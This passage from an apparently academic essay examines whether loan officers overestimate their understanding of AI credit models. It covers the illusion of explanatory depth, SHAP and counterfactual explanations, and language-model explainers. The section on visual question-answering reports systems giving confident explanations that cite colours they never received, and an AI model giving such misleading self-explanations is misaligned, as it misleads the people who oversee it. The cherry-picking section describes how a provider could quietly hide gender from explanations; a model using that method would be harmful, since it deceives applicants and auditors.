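Rozenblit and Keil suggested four causes, which Ylikoski summarises. They do not all apply equally well to a credit model.

People may confuse what they can see with what they remember. Someone looking at a bicycle can follow the chain from the pedals to the back wheel, and she counts this as something she knows from memory. The officer's screen shows an application and a score but nothing in between, so she should be less likely to make this mistake with a model than with a bicycle.

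People may also mistake understanding the upper level of a system for understanding the levels below it. A driver who knows that brakes slow the car and can name the brake lines and pads feels that she has explained the brakes, even if she doesn't know how those parts work. Similarly, a loan officer could say with complete confidence, "The model weighs your income against your debts." That sentence names two inputs and a relation between them, but the officer could say it without knowing whether a higher income always lowers the score.

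People also can't easily test their own explanations, because an explanation has no clear end. Someone who names the capital of Peru knows she has finished, but someone explaining how a lock works could always add more detail. Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that explanations are always incomplete, because a complete one would require knowledge of every variable and condition in the causal system. If so, the participants' mistake was expecting to get further than they did, not giving incomplete explanations.

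People rarely have to explain how things work, so they have few past failures to learn from. A loan officer may explain refusals every day, but applicants usually can't correct her when she describes the model wrongly. Practice might therefore make her more fluent without making her more accurate.

Adam Alter and colleagues proposed in 2010 that people overestimate their knowledge when they think about a thing abstractly, because gaps are harder to notice without detail. Other work suggests that people overestimate more when they feel they ought to know. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that people overrate their knowledge of inflation more than their knowledge of the stock market, and that they consider inflation more desirable to know about. Rozenblit and Keil doubted that desirability played much part. If it does, operators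 may be especially likely to overestimate their understanding, because customers expect a loan officer, for example, to understand credit scores.

### Knowledge that other people have

Nathaniel Rabb, Philip Fernbach and Steven Sloman proposed a more social account in 2019. In their view, people live in a community of knowledge, relying mostly on what others know, and they mistake having access to knowledge for having it. A person with a phone may feel that she knows what she could look up. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) extends this concern to answers from AI systems, which are even easier to get.

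The usual experiment varies only what people are told about the experts. In *You Understand, So I Understand* (2025), a study of expert testimony, participants read scientific information and learned either that scientists understood the phenomenon or that they did not. Participants rated their own understanding higher when the scientists understood it (an average of 3.11, against 2.70). They also rated themselves better able to explain how it worked (3.09 against 2.72), although the scientists' knowledge could not help them explain it.

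The same participants were also more inclined to believe that what they had read about existed when the scientists understood it, and this difference was about as large (3.13 against 2.73). Some of the effect may therefore come from participants finding the whole story more credible and so giving higher ratings overall, rather than from borrowing the scientists' knowledge. Even so, if the provider's engineers assure a bank's officers during training that the engineers understand the model thoroughly, the officers could feel that they understand it better without having learned anything about it.

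### Explaining a mechanism and giving reasons

Most explanation duties require people to give reasons, and people may be able to do that without discovering that they lack an explanation. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) provides the main evidence for this, from experiments on political policies.

In one experiment, 198 Americans rated their understanding of six policies, including a national flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, and then explained how two of them would work. After they gave their explanations, their average rating of their understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. The 87 participants who also stated their position on the policies both before and after explaining became slightly more moderate. Their average distance from the middle of the scale fell from 1.41 to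 1.28, out of a maximum of 3.

In the second experiment, 47 people explained how a policy would work, while 65 listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Both groups then rated their own understanding lower than before, but the drop was smaller among those who listed reasons, and that smaller drop came from participants who couldn't think of any. Only the people who explained how the policy would work became more moderate in their views. The researchers suggest that reasons can draw on values, hearsay and general principles, none of which require much knowledge of how a policy works.

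In a third experiment, participants received a 20-cent bonus that they could keep or donate to a campaign group. Among people who began with the strongest opinions, those who had listed reasons were more likely to donate than those who had explained a mechanism.

These findings became well known, but the political part has failed to replicate. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 participants, and the third once, with 343. None of the key effects was statistically significant. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a second failure, Walker and colleagues' *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (2023). Its title suggests that lowering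 people's confidence in their understanding did not make their opinions milder.

The earlier step, in which the kind of explanation affects how much confidence falls, is the one that matters for explanation duties. The claim that listing reasons leaves confidence mostly intact depends heavily on the 112 people in the second experiment, so basing a law on it would be rash. The claim is still plausible, because a person can state a reason without using any knowledge of a mechanism.

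American credit law shows how easily this could happen. A creditor must tell the applicant its principal reasons, but not how or why they counted, so an officer can write "too much existing debt" and stop there. She may be reporting her own assessment of the file, which is nearly what the participants did when they listed reasons for their opinions, or she may be reporting what drove the score, which is a claim about a mechanism. Nothing in the task makes her notice the difference.

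The Court of Justice required a fuller description in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Writing one might well expose gaps in somebody's understanding, but probably not that of the staff who deal with the customer.

### What does the fall in ratings measure?

Several researchers have questioned the assumption behind all of this, that people lower their ratings because they discover a gap in what they know about the thing they explained.

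Meyers and colleagues asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one of them, and then rate all six again. Ratings fell for the device they had explained and for the five they had not. In later experiments, trying to explain a zipper lowered people's confidence that they knew how snow forms. In an earlier unpublished paper, Roeder and Nelson found that explaining a flat tax made people less sure that they understood merit pay for teachers. Trying to explain a zipper doesn't show people what they don't know about snow, so at least part of the drop in ratings must be a more general loss of confidence.

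The Waterloo thesis offers a way to separate the two. It used ChatGPT to score the quality of participants' explanations, and compared each score with how well the participant had claimed to understand the item. The wider this gap, the more the participant's rating of their own understanding fell, but only for items they had explained. The thesis concludes that failing to explain an item makes people recognise the gaps in their knowledge of it and, for a while, feel less knowledgeable about most other things. This seems the best reading of the evidence so far. If it is right, the size of the fall is a poor measure of the gap between claimed and actual understanding. In one of the thesis's experiments, the illusion vanished once the researcher added common procedures to the list of items, so the result depends on what else people are thinking about.

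Silk-Eglit and Kurtz objected to the wording of Rozenblit and Keil's instructions. Participants first rated how well they understood a device, which they could take to mean what it is for and how to use it. They learned that the researchers wanted the physical mechanism only when they had to write it out. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz gave 83 undergraduates either the original instructions or new ones that asked specifically about physical and mechanical workings. With the new instructions, the fall in ratings after explaining disappeared for a manual air pump and shrank for a zipper. They concluded that much of the illusion arises because participants interpret the question differently before and after writing their explanation.

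The two researchers had also expected to show that people know more than they can write down. Before the explanation task, some participants had to name things similar to the device and say how each differed from it, which should have brought the mechanism to mind. Their explanations were still shallow, and the illusion grew. So the wording affects how much people claim to know, but the students still knew little about zippers.

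The switch between questions probably makes the original procedure exaggerate how far people misjudge their knowledge of mechanisms, but people switch questions outside the laboratory too. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. When a manager asks the officer whether she understands the scoring system, she will think about whether she can use it, and she can truthfully say yes. The bank may then record that its staff understand the model. A more precise question would get a more accurate answer at no cost to the bank.

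Participants might also lower their ratings because they think the researcher wants them to, or because people generally rate themselves higher the first time they are asked. Fernbach and colleagues tried to rule out the first possibility by having 111 participants state their political positions only after explaining. Their positions were still more moderate than those the other group stated before explaining. However, this check covers only opinions, and everyone in the experiment rated their understanding twice. Meyers and colleagues addressed repeated rating more directly in their second and third experiments, where a comparison group copied out a passage of text instead of explaining anything. Explaining still lowered people's ratings. But copying text isn't embarrassing, so participants who have just written a poor explanation may still feel some pressure to be modest.

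People's written explanations are better evidence of their understanding than their self-ratings. A participant who rates her understanding of a lock highly and then correctly explains only one or two parts of it has overestimated herself, whatever made her change her rating afterwards. A bank that wants to know whether its officers understand a model should therefore have them predict scores or describe the model to someone who knows it, which would reveal much more than asking them to rate themselves, even twice.

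### When coarse understanding is enough

In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil, who helped discover the illusion, grants that laypeople's theories of how things work are full of gaps and contradictions. He does not conclude that people are helpless, because scientists have gaps too. Most researchers who use brain scanners have only a modest grasp of how software turns the signals into results. An expert on cell movement relies on experts in microscopy, who rely on experts in optics. Science succeeds anyway because scientists know whom to trust and for what.

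Ordinary people have some of this skill too, and it develops early. In a preliminary study, Keil asked 25 adults and 77 schoolchildren to rate how much various subjects needed an expert. Some subjects, such as dogs that are good at hunting, had a rich causal structure, while others, such as dogs with red collars, had none. The youngest children could tell the difference only for manufactured things, but nine- and ten-year-olds did almost as well as the adults. People can evidently recognize that experts know something about hunting dogs without being able to say what it is.

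By this standard, the loan officer needs much less than a full account of the model. She could do her job well with a rough idea of what the score measures, a sense of when an application is unusual, and the name of someone to call. Much of what Article 14 of the AI Act requires is knowledge of this kind. If the bank's specialists have checked the model, she could also honestly tell an applicant that this is why the bank relies on it.

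But people consult an expert only if they notice that they need one, and the illusion makes that less likely. Some evidence suggests that breaking the illusion helps. In *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* (2020), people who had failed to explain an economic issue moved their opinions further towards a consensus of economists than towards the same consensus among members of the public. People who had not tried to explain anything made no such distinction. Failing to explain how a helicopter takes off also had this effect, which suggests that the general loss of confidence can make people more receptive to experts.

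Deferring also requires a judgement about the expert. Ylikoski notes that people can't use their own feeling of understanding to judge what others understand, so even scientists have to rely on indirect signs such as reputation. The officer has less evidence than scientists do. She might trust the provider because the bank chose it, and the bank might have chosen it because other banks had.

Deferring to others produces an explanation only if one of them has it. If the model is a points table, the risk department can forward the officer's question to someone at the provider who knows the answer, but if it is a neural network, there may be nobody who does.

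## Do people overestimate how well they understand AI outputs?

People could easily be more modest about how well they understand an AI model than about how well they understand a zipper, because they have used zippers all their lives and can see the parts, whereas they have often heard that AI is a black box. But operators often receive explanations with AI outputs, and an explanation can make people feel they understand more than they do.

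Experiments suggest that people overestimate how well they understand algorithms, even though they claim to understand them less well than they understand judges or doctors. When people are given explanations, they tend to claim that they understand more.

### A lending model and a shaded table

Chromik and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to the loan officer's position. They asked people to imagine that they were private lenders on an online platform. Each participant saw a table of 16 loan requests, with the borrowers' details and the model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. The model used seven of those details. Its estimates were explained using SHAP, a widely used method of feature attribution, which started from the average default rate of 32 per cent and showed how each detail changed the estimate. Red shading marked details that raised the risk and blue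 marked those that lowered it, with stronger colour for a larger effect. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the estimate by seven percentage points. Participants could also load more requests, or invent a borrower and see what the model predicted.

One group had 40 people from a university mailing list, most under 25, who did the tasks on a video call with a researcher. The other had 107 crowd workers, who were required to have a degree and worked alone online. Most people in both groups said they had no practical knowledge of AI.

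Participants rated their understanding of the model on a seven-point scale. A 1 meant they could name the inputs and what the model predicted, a 4 meant they understood which inputs mattered more than others, and a 7 meant they understood how much each value counted and how the inputs affected one another. The researchers explained these levels at the start, so participants knew from their first rating that the question was about how the model worked, not how to use it. The objection that Silk-Eglit and Kurtz raised against the original illusion experiments therefore has less force here.

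The online group first saw the predictions without shading. Both groups then explored the shaded table for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model behaved, predicted its output for new cases, and saw how many predictions they had got right. They rated themselves after every step.

| Step just completed | Average rating, supervised group | Average rating, online group |
|---|---|---|
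| Looking at predictions without shading | (not part of this group's session) | 4.33 |
| Exploring the shaded table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting the model's output | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online group felt they understood the model better once they had the explanations, but by the end they felt they understood it less well than before they had seen any. Some of the initial rise may have come from spending more time with the table, since no comparison group kept studying it without the shading.

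The test had eight questions. Six asked which of five ranges the model's risk estimate would fall into, and two asked which of three requests the model would rate the most or least risky. Guessing would produce 1.86 correct answers on average. After ten minutes or less with the explanations, the supervised group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66, about one more than guessing. Their answers were also closer than guesses would have been. With a correct answer counted as zero, the supervised group missed by 1.07 ranges on average and the online group by 1.22, compared with 1.7 for guessing.

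Such a score does not obviously contradict a self-rating between 4 and 5, since someone could know which inputs matter most and still put a borrower in the wrong range. There is better evidence of overestimation in how participants reacted to their scores. After seeing them, 72 of the 107 online participants and 18 of the 40 supervised participants lowered their self-ratings, evidently because they had expected to do better.

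The most important result for explanation duties is that writing an explanation lowered ratings more in the supervised group than in the online group. The supervised group's average fell by 0.65 points, and nearly half of them reduced their rating. The online group's average fell by only 0.14 points, which was not statistically significant, and three quarters of the participants did not lower their rating. Seeing the test results lowered ratings significantly in both groups, but making the predictions without learning the answers did not.

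Chromik and colleagues think that writing an explanation exposes gaps in people's understanding only when they put real effort into it. Supervised participants spent an average of 10.9 minutes on their explanations, compared with 6.7 minutes for online participants, and had explored the table for more than twice as long. Effort is a plausible cause, but the groups also differed in age and education, and a researcher watched only the supervised group.

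If it is the cause, requiring people to write explanations is a weak check on whether they understand the model. A loan officer writing her twentieth refusal of the day probably works more like the crowd workers than like a student on a video call. No one shows her where her account of the model was wrong, which is what made both groups reconsider. None of the laws described earlier requires a bank to have her predict the model's scores and then show her the actual ones.

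Six of the supervised participants thought aloud, which gives some idea of how the mistaken confidence arises. They looked for rules that always held, and remembered striking cases as shortcuts. One shortcut was that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, which overlooked the effect of another input, such as the borrower's gender. Some participants assumed that an input always pushes in the same direction, so that more dependants would always be worse than fewer. They called the AI illogical when a case broke this rule. An officer who learns about a model from memorable applicants could make the same mistakes, and then tell the next applicant the rule as a fact about the model.

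### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

The shaded table accurately summarized what SHAP had computed, but participants wanted to know how the model behaved in general, and the table did not show that directly. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) measured how often people make something up to fill such gaps. Their 200 participants were British crowd workers, four fifths of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants read about a health system that predicted whether a person had a high risk of a chronic disease.

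The researchers chose two kinds of model that are simple enough to read, so that they could guarantee the explanations were faithful. If someone drew a false conclusion, the explanation had not misdescribed the model. Participants saw four explanations, each for a different disease and patient:

- a bar chart of how important each input was to the model overall;
- a plot of how the prediction for one patient changed as two inputs varied;
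- a counterfactual explanation for one patient;
- the model itself, as an equation with a table of its weights or as a decision tree.

Each explanation came with two statements, which participants could mark as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. The bar chart, for example, showed that certain inputs were important but not whether they raised or lowered the predicted risk. One of the statements was that increasing a patient's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. Nobody could tell from the chart whether this was true of the model, although it sounds medically sensible.

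Participants did fairly well on what the explanations contained. They judged the statement correctly 85 per cent of the time for the plot, 68 per cent for the bar chart, 53 per cent for the counterfactual explanation and 50 per cent for the model itself. They did much worse at noticing what was missing. They did best at this with the counterfactual explanation, but even then only 39 per cent realised that they could not infer the answer, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing among the three options. Participants who understood more of what the explanations contained were no better at noticing what was missing.

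Their confidence was also an unreliable sign of whether they were right. On statements that an explanation settled, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who did not. But on statements that the bar chart or the model itself left unsettled, people who invented an answer were more confident than those who saw that there wasn't one. A loan officer who sees on a chart that income matters most might therefore tell an applicant that a higher income would have helped, and sound surer than a colleague who has noticed that the chart doesn't show whether higher income helps or hurts.

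Participants found the plot and the bar chart easiest to understand, and Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that seem easy are also more misleading. The counterfactual explanation supports this, since people found it harder and over-interpreted it less. But the raw model was also hard to understand, and in the researchers' regression people over-interpreted it about as often as the two easy explanations, so a difficult explanation does not necessarily make readers careful. The researchers also used different statements for each type of explanation, and although they tried to make them equally hard, some may have been more tempting than others.

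In these two experiments, the explanations were charts, numbers or short fixed texts. Explanations in ordinary sentences can mislead people even about what a system can do. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) used systems that answer questions about pictures and explain each answer. In half the cases, they secretly removed the picture's colour before the system processed it, choosing examples where this had turned a right answer into a wrong one. Eighty participants saw the picture in full colour with the question and the answer, and another eighty also saw the system's explanation. All rated how well the system recognised colours, shapes and materials, how well it understood the scene, and how competent it was overall.

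Participants who saw explanations rated the systems higher on everything, including colour, although the explanations should have made the fault easier to find. On a five-point scale, the average ratings for recognising colours ranged from 1.69 to 1.84 without explanations, depending on the system and the set of pictures, and from 1.93 to 2.36 with them. The ratings were low even with explanations because people could see that the answers were wrong, but the explanations made them slightly less likely to blame the colour fault, even though it was a simple one.

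The examples show why. One system was asked what season a picture showed and answered that it was fall "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". It had received no colour information, but it could still mention green trees because trees are usually green. Similarly, if a bank's feed of repayment records broke down, its system could still cite an applicant's repayment history, because explanations of refusals usually do. That would make it harder for the loan officer to notice the fault.

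### Judges, radiologists and algorithms

People overestimate their understanding of human decision-makers even more than their understanding of AI. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues compared the two in *The Human Black-Box* (2022), using the usual procedure, in which crowd workers rated their understanding, explained the process and rated their understanding again. In one experiment, 400 people read about the decision to release a prisoner on parole, for which either a judge or an algorithm estimated the risk of reoffending. Participants were told to write "GAP" for any step in the process they didn't know.

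Half of the participants first read that such estimates are easy and that ordinary people make them well. This group rated their understanding of the judge at 4.64 out of 7 and of the algorithm at 3.96. After trying to explain the process, they lowered these ratings to 3.26 and 3.23. So they had overestimated their understanding of both, and the overestimate was about twice as large for the judge. The other half read that the estimates are very difficult and that ordinary people are bad at them. They initially rated their understanding of the judge lower, at 3.76, but rated their understanding of the algorithm the same as the first group did.

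Bonezzi and colleagues infer that people rely on their idea of how they would decide themselves to understand how another person decides, and do this less with an algorithm. A second experiment, on reading scans for osteoarthritis, supports this. People rated their understanding of a radiologist at 4.17 and of an algorithm at 3.23. When they first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist, they rated their understanding of the radiologist at 3.25. Writing about how they differed from an algorithm had no significant effect on their rating for the algorithm.

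The same researchers found that people demand more explanation from algorithms than from humans doing the same job. The gap was largest in hiring, where agreement that the decision-maker should have to explain averaged 5.66 for an algorithm and 4.73 for a recruiter. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, suggests another reason people might demand less explanation from a judge, which is that becoming a judge takes years of competition and success in it is some evidence of sound judgement. Whatever the reason, an applicant may accept "the officer reviewed your file and was not satisfied" more readily than "the model gave you a high score", even if he learns equally little from both.

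In five experiments with 2,699 participants, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found the same illusion about doctors. Patients wrongly believed they understood how a doctor decides, which partly explained their reluctance to use medical AI. Brief explanations of the algorithm made people feel they understood it better and made them more willing to use it. The effect also appeared with real Google advertisements for an app that checks skin for cancer.

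Cadario and colleagues present this as good news, and it may be for a patient who would otherwise avoid an accurate test. But the explanations raised people's feeling of understanding. If that feeling alone is enough to make people use a product, its provider has a commercial reason to produce the feeling and less reason to find out whether customers could predict anything the product does.

According to Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2025), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, people who merely believe they can get an explanation of an algorithm feel that they understand it better, even if they never read the explanation. The researchers think access makes people feel empowered, and that people mistake this feeling for understanding. In their experiments, believing that an explanation was available also led people to rely on the algorithm without good grounds. The size of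 the effect depended on whom the explanation was for and on whether people thought it would help them use the algorithm more effectively.

This resembles the finding in the previous section that people feel they understand what scientists understand. The participants were considering algorithms as consumers, but the same worry could also apply to office workers because of how their software is designed. A loan officer whose screen has a button marked "Why this score?" could feel better informed than a colleague without one, even if she has never pressed it.

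### Language models as explainers

A bank can now connect a language model to its scoring system so the officer can ask questions and get answers in plain English. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), users saw charts of how an AI system had reached its decisions, with and without an explanation written by a language model. The written explanations raised users' ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on average and their trust in the system by 0.26. Almost all of the rise in trust was associated with the rise in self-rated understanding. Both measures are self-ratings, so a fluent text could have raised them just as much without improving users' actual understanding.

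*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group received only the advice. The others could also look up several kinds of explanation through a dashboard, one of two chatbots with fixed menus, or free conversation with an assistant built on GPT-4. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models have long surpassed it.

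To test understanding, the researchers asked participants which three details of the application had mattered most, and compared their choices with the system's feature attributions. The participants who talked to GPT-4 did significantly worse than each of the other groups given explanations. They also took the longest, averaging 62 minutes, compared with 34 for the dashboard group.

This measure is imperfect because participants named the details that had influenced their own decision, and a poor match with the attributions could just mean that they had made up their own minds. Their behaviour makes that unlikely. When participants were initially right and the AI system contradicted them, those in the GPT-4 group kept their answer only 11 per cent of the time on average, compared with 29 per cent in the dashboard group and 57 per cent among people who had no explanations. Yet the GPT-4 group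 had a worse idea than the dashboard group of what the system based its answers on.

The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth. That explanation would fit, but they did not show it for the GPT-4 group. They compared how well people felt they understood the system only across the dashboard and the two menu chatbots, and found no significant difference.

Talking to a language model can also improve real understanding. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, a 2025 study, tested people on 14 statements about a topic that a language model had explained to them. They did better when the researchers set the model up to develop the explanation together with the user. People who did more of the explaining themselves also tended to score higher. That correlation was weak (0.16) and may partly arise because people who understand a topic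 have more to say about it, but it is consistent with the results from Chromik and colleagues' supervised group, where people who worked hard at an explanation got a more realistic view of their own understanding. The officer would probably learn more from an assistant that asked her why she thought the score was high than from one that told her why.

### Judging one's own work with AI

An operator who must answer for her decisions also has to judge how well she makes them with the model's help. Most of the recent experiments study this judgment, which is different from understanding the model.

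In the best-known study of this question, *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about 3 points higher than people normally do but overestimated their scores by about 4 points, according to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026). WBUR (2026) reported that participants who knew more about AI tended to be more confident and to judge their own performance less accurately. A bank's most AI-literate officer may therefore not be the best judge of when to doubt the bank's scoring system.

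The overestimate does not appear in every study. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted how many questions they would get right in a final test of six, and on average they predicted too few. Those who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions and those who had worked with ordinary AI assistance by 0.53, but the differences between the study's five groups were not significant. The two experiments used different tasks and different kinds of estimate, so they do not directly contradict each other, but they do show that using AI does not always make people overconfident. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) cites studies in which relying on external systems inflated people's sense of what they knew, and describes the declines in the accuracy of their judgement as small to moderate.

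People may also underestimate how much they use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI for 33 per cent of a set of tasks, but the actual rate was 47 per cent. For the easy tasks, the figures were 20 and 38 per cent, and the researchers found no evidence that using AI saved time or effort.

This result bears on the law more directly than the test scores do, because a bank's duties can depend on an officer's statement that she treats the AI's score as one factor among several. The experiment doesn't show that her statement would be wrong, since choosing to open an AI tool is different from being swayed by a number already on the screen. It is still a reason to compare her statement with the record of how often she has departed from the score.

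### Would professionals do better?

Hardly anyone in these experiments made such decisions for a living. Most were crowd workers or students, and they spent between a few minutes and about an hour with the systems. Chromik and colleagues warn that physicians and risk managers may reason very differently from their participants.

The little evidence cited on specialists is not encouraging. Kaur and colleagues found in 2020 that data scientists and machine-learning engineers took the charts from explanation tools at face value and failed to use them to uncover problems in the data or the model. In 2018, Collaris and colleagues observed that their users in fraud detection did not question explanations of individual cases, even when the researchers provoked them to. In the survey by Xuan and colleagues, people with a technical background were better at reading what an explanation contained, but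 not significantly better at noticing what it left out. People with more education did better at both.

Loan officers have two advantages over the participants. They know about credit, and they see the same model every day. Knowing about credit could help or hurt. It helps an officer notice an absurd score, but it also lets her think of a plausible reason for any other score, whether or not the model used that reason. Daily contact should help only if she finds out when she is wrong. One of Chromik and colleagues' participants said he would understand the model much better if he could repeat the whole procedure, and 85 per cent of the supervised group and 69 per cent of the online group agreed that the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding. They valued the cycle of predicting, checking and correcting, which an officer can process many applications without ever going through.

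## Do feature scores and what-if explanations help operators?

When a loan officer uses software to find out why an applicant's score is so high, she typically gets a list of feature scores (a feature attribution) or a what-if (a counterfactual explanation). Both can be faithful to the model and still lead her to tell the applicant something false. An invented model illustrates this most easily because it can be small enough for anyone to check every statement about it.

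Suppose the bank's model considers only whether an applicant has high debt and whether he has a short job history. It estimates his risk of default like this:

| | Long job history | Short job history |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 10% | 10% |
| High debt | 10% | 70% |

The bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 20 per cent, so it turns down only the applicants with both high debt and a short job history.

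### How Shapley values share out the risk

SHAP, the method behind the shaded table in Chromik and colleagues' lending experiment, calculates Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley published them in 1953 as a way to divide a game's winnings among players who had earned them together. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's risk and a baseline. The software starts from the baseline and switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how far each switch moves the risk. It does this for every possible order and averages the results for each input.

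Take a refused applicant, whose risk is 70 per cent, and compare him with someone who has low debt and a long job history, whose risk is 10 per cent. There are 60 points to share out and two possible orders:

- Debt, then job history: the high debt leaves the risk at 10, so it gets 0 points. The short job history then raises the risk from 10 to 70, so it gets 60.
- Job history, then debt: the short job history gets 0 points and the high debt gets 60.

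The score for high debt is therefore (0 + 60) / 2 = 30 points, and the score for the short job history is also 30. The two scores add up to the full 60 points.

The officer sees "high debt +30, short job history +30". Clearing the debt would take 60 points off the applicant's risk and get him the loan. But she could easily conclude that it would take off only 30, leaving his risk at 40 per cent, so she might tell him not to bother. She might also tell the next applicant, who has high debt but a long job history, that the debt adds 30 points to his risk, when it adds none.

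The arithmetic is right, but each score is an average over different starting points, and no change an applicant could make would move the risk by 30. According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, the scores mean what people expect only if the model is additive, meaning that its output is a sum of parts that each depend on one input. The points table described earlier is additive, since every applicant loses 25 points for a second loan. In the two-input model, debt matters only when combined with a short job history, and the Shapley calculation splits the combined effect equally between the two inputs.

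The same paper shows this in a model of heart disease. When the researchers plotted the age scores of similar patients, the scores rose with age, so a doctor would naturally think that the model predicted higher risk for older patients. But when they raised one of these patients' age and kept everything else the same, the predicted risk fell. The plot showed only the scores for age, but changing a patient's age can also change the scores for other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise.

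### Two what-if explanations, both true

The refused applicant could instead receive a counterfactual explanation: "With low debt, your risk would be 10 per cent." This is true and corrects the officer's mistake about what clearing the debt would achieve. With a longer job history, his risk would also be 10 per cent.

Each statement leaves out something he might want to know. If he hears only about debt, he won't learn that he could also get the loan by staying in his job longer, which might be easier. He may also conclude that the bank doesn't lend to people with high debt, and an officer who reads the same sentence about many applicants may come to believe it too. Hearing both statements would tell him nearly everything about this model. But a model with 20 yes-or-no inputs has more than a million possible combinations of inputs, and no one would read a list of all the changes that would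 have worked.

A counterfactual explanation is also based on the applicant's circumstances on the day she applied. The Explanation Cards paper gives the example of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her and suggests that she raise her balance to $14,000. She works out that she would have enough by 34 if she earned $5,000 more a year and saved all of it. Her plan assumes that the suggestion will still hold when she is two years older and earns more, and that saving more than the bank suggested could not hurt. With a complicated model, any of these assumptions can fail, and she can't tell from the explanation whether they do.

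### Why correct explanations disagree

An officer with two explanation tools may get two different answers about the same applicant. Neither tool need be broken, because "how much did debt contribute?" has several reasonable meanings. Here are four ways to score the refused applicant in the two-input model:

| Method | High debt | Short job history |
|---|---|---|
| Add each problem on its own to an application with neither | 0 | 0 |
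| Remove each problem on its own from the refused application | 60 | 60 |
| Shapley values, compared with an applicant who has neither problem | 30 | 30 |
| Shapley values, compared with the average applicant | 16.5 | 40.5 |

The last row uses the more usual baseline for SHAP, the model's average prediction. It assumes that half of all applicants have high debt, one in ten has a short job history, and the two are unrelated. One applicant in 20 then has both, and the average risk is 13 per cent. The average is 16 per cent among people with high debt and 40 per cent among people with a short job history.

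Debt therefore adds 3 points if it comes first (from 13 to 16) and 30 if it comes second (from 40 to 70), an average of 16.5. Job history adds 27 or 54, an average of 40.5. The model and the applicant haven't changed, but the short job history is now the main reason for the refusal because it is rarer than the debt among the other applicants. American creditors can similarly change an applicant's principal reason by choosing whom to compare him with.

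LIME, another popular attribution method, fits a simple model to the AI's outputs for inputs close to the applicant's, so its scores can depend on how "close" is defined. Programs that generate counterfactual explanations often search at random and stop at the first one that works, so a second run may give a different answer. Researchers call such differences between explanations the disagreement problem.

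### Choosing a flattering explanation

If several explanations are true, whoever chooses between them can choose the one that makes the bank look best. In the two-input model, each counterfactual explanation changes only one input, so a rule to report the explanation with the fewest changes doesn't settle which to use. The bank could always cite debt, which sounds prudent, and never job history, which might look unfair to young people.

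*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives a more troubling example. A lender called Bob rejects Alice and tells her she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. Bob had said he preferred explanations with fewer changes, and by that standard he should have told her about gender. The researchers call an explanation cherry-picked if it is not the best by the provider's real criterion.

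A provider can get round this by announcing a criterion after seeing the options. In another of their examples, the applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The explanation with the fewest changes involves a higher income and being male. If the provider measures the overall size of the changes instead, the best explanation is an income of €26,000, a permanent job and being one year older. The explanation then no longer mentions gender, and the provider can cite a respectable rule for choosing it.

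The researchers then tried this on real income data. They secretly avoided explanations that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status, while claiming to choose those with the fewest changes. An auditor who had the code and checked the first ten cases would have found nothing wrong, but eight of the first 100 cases revealed the deception. The usual measures of quality may not reveal it either. The researchers compared 100 pairs of runs, in which one run avoided the forbidden features and the other did not. In 25 pairs, the run that avoided them needed fewer changes on average.

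These cases are constructed, so they are not evidence that lenders do this. But they show that an officer, who sees only the explanation on her screen, has little protection against passing on a convenient one in good faith. Hinns and colleagues think the practice is infeasible to detect from the explanations alone under almost all realistic conditions. They recommend that providers fix the method, the criterion and the random settings in advance, preferably under an industry-wide standard.

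### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

The officer has to answer the applicant and also decide whether to follow the score. An explanation she could not repeat accurately might still be useful if it helped her notice wrong scores.

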